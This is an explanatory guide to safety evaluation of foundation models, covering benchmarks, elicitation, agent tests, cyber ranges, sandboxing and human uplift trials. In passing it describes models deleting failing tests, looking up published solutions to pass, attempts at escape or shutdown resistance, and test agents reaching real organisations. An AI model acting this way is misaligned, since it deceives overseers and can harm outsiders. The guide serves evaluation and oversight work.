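# Evaluating foundation models for material safety risks: methods for regulators and independent experts

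## What is a safety evaluation of a foundation model?

A safety evaluation of a foundation model is an empirical test of whether the model could contribute to serious harm. Evaluators give the model questions or tasks, or observe people working with its help, and judge the results against criteria they have set. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and outside specialists and government bodies run their own. According to the European Commission, EU law also requires developers of the most capable models to carry them out. The results help developers decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

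A *foundation model* is a large model, trained on broad data, that can do many different tasks. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4 ran ChatGPT and, through a programming interface, many other companies' products. The term in EU law is "general-purpose AI model". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier model" only for the most capable foundation models, and most safety evaluation concentrates on those.

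The idea of testing for very large harms dates from 2023. Researchers already tested language models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness when Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), proposed adding tests for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They distinguished what a model is able to do from what it is inclined to do. As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong ends. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed safety standards that included dangerous-capability tests and scrutiny by outside experts. For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), researchers interviewed 16 experts and found no agreement on what "evaluation"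 meant. Some used it only for tests of the model and its outputs, while others included studies of a model in use and its effects on people and society. The term is still ambiguous. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks, but warns in a footnote that other people use the word for the whole testing exercise.

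### The basic terms

A regulator might fear that a new model could help an untrained person produce a dangerous virus. That fear involves several questions, and evaluators have a separate term for each.

A *capability* is something the model can do when evaluators have brought out its best performance. If the model can find the error in a failed laboratory protocol, given good instructions and the right tools, it has that capability, even if it gives a useless answer to a casual question. The Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers use a finer distinction from Sharkey and others (2023), based on a model's "affordances", meaning the tools and opportunities its environment gives it. Absolute capabilities are everything the model could do with any affordances. Reachable capabilities are what it could do, now or later, starting from the affordances it has, and contextual capabilities are what it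 can do right now. A model with a command line and an internet connection but no browser cannot browse the web right now, but if it can install a browser, browsing is a reachable capability. For regulators assessing a model that anyone may download and modify, something close to the absolute notion seems right, because users will supply whatever tools the developer left out.

*Propensity* is what a model tends to do when it can act in several ways. For example, a model given a program that fails a test might fix the program or delete the test without saying so. How often it deletes the test is part of its propensity, and cannot be inferred from its programming skill alone.

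A *safeguard* is a measure that keeps a capability from being misused, such as a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens before they reach the model. Trained refusals are safeguards too, but they can also be described as propensities. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, illustrates propensity with a model whose training makes it nearly always refuse to write discriminatory text. Knowing whether the refusals were active during a test matters more than the label, because a score of zero on dangerous biology questions could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refused to answer, and these call for different decisions.

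*Elicitation* is the work of bringing out a model's full capability. An evaluator whose first prompt gets a vague answer might rewrite the prompt, give the model a search tool, allow fifty attempts or train the model further on biology papers. The International Network's guide warns that weak elicitation leads evaluators to underestimate a model, and that elicitation fitted too closely to the test can also mislead them. Safety evaluators usually need a stricter definition than the guide's, which allows elicitation to stop short of the model's upper limit. Typical performance may matter to someone choosing office software, but someone worried about a determined attacker needs to know the upper limit, because the attacker will not stop at the first prompt.

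The *harness* is the software around the model during a test. It might let the model type commands into a computer, return the results and keep a record of earlier steps. *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, argues that this layer now determines what a score means on a benchmark, a standard set of test items used to compare models. A model that can run and correct its own code is plainly taking a different test from one that must write code without running it, so the claim is more plausible than it may sound.

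A *threshold* is a level of capability or risk that requires a stated action once a model reaches it. In early 2025, the developer Anthropic had a threshold that required stricter safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That May, as Bommasani and colleagues recount, Anthropic added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It did not wait for a result that clearly put the model over the threshold.

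### What counts as a material safety risk

The phrase "material safety risk" has no settled legal definition. A practical reading is a risk of serious harm large enough to affect whether or how a developer releases a model, or how people use it. An example is a real chance that a chatbot could guide a novice through a chemical attack.

The nearest phrase in American policy is "material risks". In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three scholars for advice that would include guardrails against such risks. In the resulting report, Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should balance these risks against the technology's benefits. They also advise policymakers to assess a foundation model's *marginal* risk, the danger it adds beyond what society already tolerates from older technologies such as search engines. This test is sensible because, without it, any model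 that can repeat a chemistry textbook would seem dangerous.

"Systemic risk", by contrast, is a legal term. The EU's AI Act (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is broader than material safety risk in that it includes fundamental rights generally, but it could exclude a material risk posed by a modest model that someone had adapted to a single dangerous purpose.

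"Systemic risk" has a second meaning in the California report. Bommasani and colleagues follow an international scientific review in using it for risks that come from the widespread use of AI, such as disruption of the labour market or dependence on a few suppliers. They class cyberattacks and biological attacks as "malicious use". An AI-assisted cyberattack could therefore be a systemic risk in an EU document and malicious use in a Californian one, so readers comparing the two have to check which meaning applies.

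The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A capability test provides only part of the information needed to assess risk, because the probability of harm also depends on who can access the model and what they want to do with it.

### The risks that evaluators usually test

Four areas dominate. They are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

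For chemical and biological weapons, evaluators assess whether the model would get someone past a step that would otherwise have stopped them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes its members' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which gives hands-on laboratory skill as a possible "bottleneck" of this kind. Developers often group these weapons with radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN.

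Cyber evaluations cover the stages of an attack. Shevlane and colleagues list finding weaknesses in a system, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions once inside and avoiding detection. Concern about cyber risks has since spread well beyond AI specialists. In June 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, issued a formal warning about systemic cyber risks from frontier models.

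*Loss of control* means that a model operates in harmful ways without a human overseer's direct control. Evaluators test both a model's capabilities (whether it could break out of its computing environment, acquire money and computing power, or copy itself elsewhere) and its propensities (whether it resists being shut down or pursues goals that nobody gave it). Developers also commonly test whether a model can carry out AI research autonomously, which is a related concern because such research could produce other dangerous systems.

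Harmful manipulation concerns a model's ability to change people's beliefs, even towards false ones, or to get them to do things they otherwise would not do. Shevlane and colleagues listed it in 2023, but the Frontier Model Forum left it out of the typical targets it described in April 2025. Company practice has since changed. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation and misalignment to its safety framework.

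Foundation models also cause other harms, including fraud, biased decisions and fabricated intimate images. Bommasani and colleagues put these among the risks with established evidence in mid-2025, and AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among those where the evidence was still unclear but growing. This is partly why evaluations are so important in the four areas. Insurers can estimate the risk of car crashes by counting past ones, but estimating the risk of biological attacks that way would mean waiting for a series of them to happen.

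### Why product testing does not transfer directly

Governments have long tested dangerous products, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) rightly notes that regulators have dealt with complex, novel technologies before. The practice of requiring evidence before sale applies fairly well to foundation models, though the existing test methods apply less well.

The Ada Lovelace Institute uses a comparison with paracetamol to show why foundation models are hard to evaluate. Paracetamol tablets are identical and have an intended use, a known dose and defined risks, so a regulator can test the drug for that use and expect every tablet to behave the same way. A foundation model has no single use. It may draft contracts in one office and write software in another, and other firms can train it further for purposes its developer never considered. Further training can also undo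 its safeguards, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

A model's behaviour also varies from run to run. Most models produce text by sampling, which means they draw each next piece of text at random from a set of likely continuations. The same question can therefore get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. A tester who tries once will almost certainly record a failure, but the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Whether the model "can" do the task therefore depends on how many attempts the evaluator thinks a real attacker would make, and on whether the attacker could recognise the one that worked.

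People rarely use a model on its own. They use a product that filters inputs and outputs and may give the model a search engine, a calculator or access to other software. These additions can hide some of the model's abilities or give it new ones. The European Commission treats a model's autonomy and use of tools as factors that can determine whether it counts as a model with systemic risk. Yet much of the research still concerns the model alone, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out. The UK AI Security Institute says that how to measure whole systems is an open question.

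A shortage of theory underlies all this. Aerospace engineers can use well-tested physics to infer from a limited set of trials what will happen in untested conditions. Nobody has a comparable theory for foundation models, which is one reason it is hard to determine what a regulator may conclude from a test.

### Who evaluates, and what they want to learn

Four kinds of evaluator do most of the work that matters to regulators, and they do not all want the same thing from it.

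The developer tests its own model. It knows the design and has the fullest access, and Shevlane and colleagues thought there was no substitute for this. Its safety tests mainly check whether the model has reached a threshold in the company's own policy, which determines the safeguards the model needs before release. Companies began to publish such policies in September 2023, and METR, a non-profit that itself evaluates models, counts twelve companies with one in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Developers also test to show that their model beats a competitor's, and readers of published scores should distinguish the two purposes.

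External evaluators work outside the company, usually by agreement with it. They often bring expertise the developer lacks, and they check whether its conclusions hold when someone else does the testing. How aggressively they test depends partly on their instructions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers observe that some companies want an adversarial test of their system, while others may only want results that look like compliance. Academics, journalists and civil society groups sometimes test models without an agreement, though generally with only the access an ordinary customer has.

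Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) want to understand these models without relying on the developers' word. They also want better methods of measurement, and some have national aims. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, promises that the centre will advocate for American interests in international discussions of evaluation (NIST, 2026). These institutes' evaluations do not certify that a model is safe. In early 2024 the British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said its goal was not to designate any system as "safe".

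According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the EU's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the AI Act or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. An appointed expert therefore needs to determine whether the evidence supports a particular legal finding. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

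## How do automated tests measure dangerous capabilities?

In an automated evaluation, a model works through a fixed set of tasks and software scores the results. This is usually the cheapest way to test a model at scale, and probably the first kind of test a new external evaluator will run. Two government documents explain how to do it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its guide in July 2026 and based it partly on the American NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It does not appear to have published a final version since. In November NIST also asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a separate draft that does not replace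 AI 800-2.

### Deciding what to measure

Evaluators first write down why they are testing. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, recommends working out which decision the test will inform, who will make it and what results would change it, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This advice is especially useful for regulators, who have little reason to run a test if no possible score would change what they do next.

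The next step is to define the *construct*, the specific ability the test should measure. "Dangerous chemistry knowledge" is too vague because it could mean recalling facts, planning a synthesis or working out why an experiment failed, and a model might be good at one of these and poor at another.

A recent chemistry test shows how easily the different things a test measures get mixed up. In October 2026, the company Scale AI released DualChem, developed with CAISI, which by then had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same answer could be used for good or bad ends. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly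 67%. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to learn how models handle ambiguous requests and how much uplift a novice could get.

The accuracy figures do not measure uplift. A correct answer gives no uplift to a novice who could have found it in a textbook or who lacks the skill to use it, and finding out which novices benefit requires a study with human participants. Scale also found that models answered most questions even when they had recognised them as dual-use. This result concerns the models' propensities and safeguards, and is little evidence of their knowledge of chemistry. The Network advises evaluators to measure such components separately. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a study of construct validity in language-model benchmarks, similarly recommends defining the phenomenon and then measuring only that.

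### Saturation and contamination

After defining the construct, evaluators choose or build tasks. The Network's guide covers only existing tests. It advises evaluators to write down what each one is supposed to measure and to read the test items where possible. Government evaluators often combine public material with their own. For one evaluation, NIST took 285 difficult hacking puzzles from a platform at Arizona State University and added a non-public test of whether a model could rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language.

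A test is *saturated* when the best models all score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. If three successive models score 96%, 97% and 97% on a virology quiz, the third might be far more capable than the first, but the quiz has too few hard questions to show it. Saturation is a particular problem in safety work because much of the value of these tests is in ruling out dangerous abilities. A low score, after serious elicitation, is some evidence that a model lacks such an ability. When a model scores highly on a quiz, evaluators need a harder test to find out whether it could also do the more difficult tasks they fear.

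*Contamination* occurs when a model has already met the test questions, or close copies of them, during training, so its score partly reflects memory. Developers train models on data from the web, where public tests circulate, so this can happen by accident. The usual protection is to keep the questions or the answers private, as Scale did with DualChem. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a broader programme that NIST began in July 2026. Outside experts submit data sets, NIST runs models on them in a closed environment, and developers learn how their models did without getting the data for training. The first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not mainly test dangerous capabilities, but the same arrangement would suit tests that do.

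Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to find flawed ones. According to AISI's summary, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's approach is to be as open as possible about aims and methods while withholding sensitive material such as weapons-related data sets.

### Fixing the protocol and eliciting the capability

The *protocol* is the full set of procedures for the test, including the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts and the method of scoring. The Network distinguishes between consistent scoring and consistent prompting. Evaluators should always score every model's answers in the same way, but whether they should use the same prompts depends on what they want to know. Identical prompts help show how well a particular prompt works across models. But if a prompt happens to suit one model badly, the result is weak evidence of what that model could do for someone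 who wrote a better one. When testing for dangerous capabilities, evaluators should therefore usually adapt the prompt to each model, even though this makes scores harder to compare.

If an evaluator tries forty prompts during elicitation and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck, because some prompts will do well on those particular questions by chance. The Network therefore recommends dividing the items into three separate sets. Evaluators use two to five items to explore the model's behaviour by hand, 70–80% of the items to tune prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. They should not look at the final set during tuning. The Network regards breaking this separation as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

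The split makes the final score less precise. A model that gets 67% of 600 questions right has a margin of error of about four percentage points at the 95% confidence level. If only 150 questions remain for the final score, the margin is about 7.5 points. The Network treats its percentages for the split as a rule of thumb because the absolute number of items in a set is usually what matters.

Some settings affect results in ways that readers may not expect. Models can give different outputs on different runs even when evaluators set sampling randomness to zero. Two hosting companies may also offer a model under the same name but with different limits on input length, or in a compressed form that performs worse. Evaluators should record these details, along with how much reasoning they allowed the model and whether its safeguards were on.

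### Running and grading

The Network advises starting with a small run to catch bugs, then running the full test with several trials per item. Evaluators should keep complete logs and record the versions of the model and the test code, without which nobody can later work out what produced the score. They also have to decide how to combine the trials. A model that solves an item in three of ten trials scores 30% on that item by averaging, 100% if one success is enough, and 0% by majority vote. The one-success rule is the realistic one for an attacker who can keep trying.

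Software can grade multiple-choice answers exactly, but it has much more trouble with a page of laboratory advice, which two competent chemists might word in completely different ways. Evaluators therefore often have a second language model grade such answers using a *rubric*, in which experts have set out what an answer must contain to earn each score. This method is somewhat circular, because the best automatic tools for deciding whether two passages mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested.

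Grader errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a model truly succeeds on 2% of items, and the grader catches every success but also passes 5% of the failures. The reported score will be about 7%, and most of those passes will be errors. This is why the Network wants evaluators to check the grader against human judgement on a representative sample. That sample can also help correct the score. If experts regrade 200 answers and find that the grader's pass rate is four points too high, evaluators can adjust the overall score, adding the uncertainty from checking only 200. Human graders can disagree with each other, so it's worth measuring how often they do.

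Automatic grading also affects what gets tested, because evaluators tend to choose abilities that a machine can score. It is easy to score whether a model recalls the right temperature for a reaction, but hard to score whether it would notice that a real reaction has gone wrong. Readers could easily mistake a test made up of recall questions for a test of laboratory skill.

### Debugging and reporting

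A score can overstate or understate a model's capabilities, and often evaluators can only find out by reading the transcripts. The score may be too low because the model misunderstood the required format or refused without quite saying so, or too high because it found the answers instead of working them out. NIST found that on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved tasks using solutions published online in three instances, and OpenAI's o3 had done so in one. Evaluators who cannot read thousands of transcripts may use another model to scan them for cheating, but they also need to check that model's results against human judgement. The Network also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, since a large gap may mean that the evaluator is testing a badly configured copy of the model.

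The final report should give the score's uncertainty as well as the score. Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, discusses how to calculate it. According to ExecutiveGov, AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed test from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Regulators nearly always want the second, because the 600 questions in DualChem, for example, are only a small sample of what a terrorist might ask. Another sample might have produced a different score, which adds to the uncertainty. NIST demonstrates a family of statistical models for estimating this uncertainty, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, and finds that in many cases the statistical models quantify it more precisely than current techniques.

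An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points NIST to research on reliability. Two models could both score 50%, one by always solving the same half of the tasks and the other by solving every task half of the time. The first is more useful to an office that needs predictable work, but the second is more useful to a patient attacker, who can retry each task until the model succeeds.

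### Tests of agents

Evaluators run a model as an *agent* to test whether it could carry out a cyberattack. Questions and answers cannot show this, because an attack is a long series of actions that depend on each other. An agent gets a goal and works towards it through the harness, choosing each command based on the last result, until it finishes or uses up its budget. Scoring can be fairly simple, since software can check whether a program now passes its tests or whether the model has obtained a hidden string of text.

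The Network left agent tests out of its July guide, although it thinks many of the same practices apply. AISI reports that members will give agent tests particular attention next. More can vary in these tests. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who works on AI evaluation, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each move from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variance to the result.

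Long tasks also magnify small differences between models. A model that has a 90% chance of completing each step of a 32-step task will complete the whole task about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 72%. This arithmetic is rough, because real agents can retry failed steps, but it helps explain how models can go from nearly always failing a test to usually passing it within one or two releases.

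### METR's time horizon

METR summarizes an agent's performance on many tasks as a single number, the *50% time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model can complete half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take the expert two hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

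METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR first measures how long the tasks take people. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of them as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one expert an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates by experts or times from quality checks.

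METR then chooses a harness using a small set of development tasks and makes six independent runs of the model on each task in a larger test set, or roughly a thousand runs. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR rescores those where necessary. The whole process takes at least a week or two.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. It is a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. One way to write it is

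P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance at a 30-minute task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour task. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures.

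The curve averages over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A regulator therefore cannot use the curve to determine whether a model can do a particular dangerous task.

METR acknowledges other limits. The experts are new to each task, so they probably take longer than someone who does similar work every day. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to what a new contractor could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could. The tasks are also tidier than real work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Horizons in other fields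 have shown similar exponential growth but very different absolute lengths.

METR's time-horizon estimates are unreliable above about 16 hours. METR added a notice saying so on 8 May 2026, the day it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original tasks take humans between one second and 16 hours. The time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half, so estimating it requires tasks both shorter and longer than that. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, it fails so few that the estimate depends mainly on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

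The ceiling remained even after METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January using a larger set of tasks. Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is slow and expensive. To time a 40-hour task, METR would need several experts to each spend a working week on it and succeed. In the meantime, the 80% horizon should remain measurable for longer than the 50% horizon because it is always shorter. When β is 1, it is a quarter as long.

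### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute tests cyber capability more directly with a *cyber range*, a simulated network that a model can attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one that the institute uses, "The Last Ones". It imitates a company's network of several machines, and the model's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which the designers grouped into nine milestones so that evaluators can give credit for partial progress. In the runs the paper analyses, a model can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. When the record of a run becomes too long for the model to read at once, the harness condenses it.

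In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. In May it reported six of ten for a newer checkpoint of the model (a version saved later in its development) and three of ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Ten attempts each are too few to conclude that the newer checkpoint is twice as good as the other two.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. For small numbers of attempts, the *Wilson interval* is a good choice. If p is the observed success rate, n the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

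[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in ten, this gives a range of about 11% to 60%, and for six in ten, about 31% to 83%. The ranges overlap heavily, so a true rate of 45%, for instance, would fit both results.

Overlapping intervals do not by themselves prove that two results are indistinguishable, but a direct comparison leads to the same conclusion. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same underlying success rate and produced nine successes between them in twenty attempts, a gap of three or more in either direction would still occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). An evaluator would need about 40 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that could require four billion tokens per model, which helps explain why evaluators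 stop at ten attempts.

Ten attempts are still enough to show that Mythos Preview was able to finish this attack, because it succeeded completely in three of them. Even a true success rate of 11%, the bottom of the range, would be enough for an attacker who could make several attempts. Failures are much weaker evidence. A model that fails all ten attempts has a Wilson interval of zero to about 28%, so a regulator should be slow to treat "0 out of 10" as proof that a model cannot do something. These intervals also cover only chance variation between attempts on one simulated network, not how a model would do on a different one.

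### Why agent tests need isolation

An agent test of hacking ability could cause harm while it runs, unlike a multiple-choice test, because evaluators give the model working tools and ask it to break into something. They therefore run it in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment from which the model should be unable to affect anything else. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that mistakes in the set-up of evaluations had let its models reach three real organisations.

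The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since published advice on preventing and handling such incidents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision. According to a summary of the technical practices in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, evaluators should give agents the least access they need, use computing infrastructure only once, allow connections only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway, and be able to stop an agent quickly. The agencies advise designing these controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. That seems right for cyber tests in particular, since they aim to measure agents' skill at finding such mistakes.

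Isolation also makes the results more accurate, since a model without internet access cannot look up the solutions as GPT-5 did. But it makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker's model could search the web. Evaluators can supply offline copies of manuals and software libraries, but they have to guess what the model would have looked for, and a model that fails because a manual is missing will look safer than it is.

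## How do tests with people measure misuse risk?

A person trying to misuse a model may ask the wrong question, believe a wrong answer or ruin the sample. Automated tests leave out these mistakes, so evaluators also run tests with people. In *expert probing*, specialists question the model and judge whether its help would matter to an attacker. In an *uplift trial*, researchers compare people who have the model with people who do not. In a *safeguard test*, a team tries to get help that the model should refuse to give and records how much effort it takes.

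### Expert probing

Expert probing starts with a threat scenario, which describes who the attacker is, what they want to make and where they would probably get stuck. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually base these scenarios on historical data and on experts' analysis of what models will soon be able to do. Specialists then question the model about the difficult steps. A virologist might describe a failed experiment, ask what went wrong and keep following up as a confused student would. The specialists judge whether the answers were correct and complete, and whether the attacker could have found them with a search engine. Developers often bring in outside firms for this work. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) names SecureBio and Red Queen Bio as two that work on biology.

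The main advantage of expert testing over a fixed set of questions is that experts can react to the answers. They can press the model when a reply is vague, and they may notice when a fluent reply describes a procedure that would never work. The weakness is that experts have to guess what their own knowledge is adding. A virologist who reads incomplete instructions may fill the gaps without noticing, whereas a novice would be stuck.

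For this reason, developers may also test novices. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rough sequence. Developers first check whether a new model is weaker than one they already consider safe. If it isn't, they test whether it removes a bottleneck that experts have identified. If no bottleneck seems to remain, they may have novices work through a simulation of the attack, with and without the model.

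### Uplift trials

An uplift trial works like a drug trial. Researchers recruit people whose skills match the attacker they are worried about, then randomly assign them to work with or without the model. Both groups get the same task, the same amount of time and usually the same internet access. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use the model might be more able or more motivated than the others, and researchers couldn't tell how much of their success came from the model.

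Researchers often report the result as a *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = share who succeed with the model / share who succeed without it

A ratio of 2 means that people with the model succeed twice as often as people without it, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio alone can mislead, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give 2. Regulators should also ask for the two success rates.

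Some trials take place entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices were evidently not making full use of the models' abilities. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help.

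Someone who can answer questions accurately may still be unable to grow a virus. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study of people with no experience in a biology laboratory, calls gains in practical ability "real uplift" to distinguish them from gains in knowledge. Measuring real uplift requires a *wet lab*, where people handle biological materials.

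### The wet-lab trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest wet-lab trial so far. The trial tested whether models help novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked.

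All participants had four hours of training in how to use models before the draw. They then got five tasks, each stated only as a goal. They had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The researchers had registered this measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial tested how much the models could help, not how well their safeguards worked.

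Four of the 77 participants with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
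| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance, and the group with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, against 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. This comparison is less reliable because people left the trial after being randomly assigned to groups, so those who stayed in each group may have differed.

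Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a *post hoc* statistical analysis, meaning one they had not originally planned. They estimated that access to AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, the true figure has a 95% chance of being in that range, and there is about an 85% chance that the AI models helped at all.

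### Why the result is inconclusive

The trial neither shows uplift nor rules it out. The post-hoc interval is consistent with models making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, but also with models more than doubling their chance of success. The registered measure is even less precise, with a risk ratio of 0.79 and a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 (both intervals have the same upper end).

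The main problem is that so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial assuming completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 17%. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher completion rate.

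The trial still shows that a very large benefit to the average novice is unlikely. It also shows how well novices do without models, which experts had disagreed about. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), says that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The trial also gives a reason to be careful with expert judgement. In a survey, specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records in prediction, had forecast that 12% of the novices would finish with the internet alone and 27% with models. They overestimated success in both groups, and the gap they expected did not appear.

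The trial's resemblance to a real attempt is harder to judge. Participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks, some of them simplified, so a real attempt would be harder in these respects. But an attacker could work for years, while participants had at most 156 hours and could not study at home. A regulator also has to consider the most capable and persistent attackers, and the average result for 77 people, most of them students, may be a poor guide to what those attackers could do.

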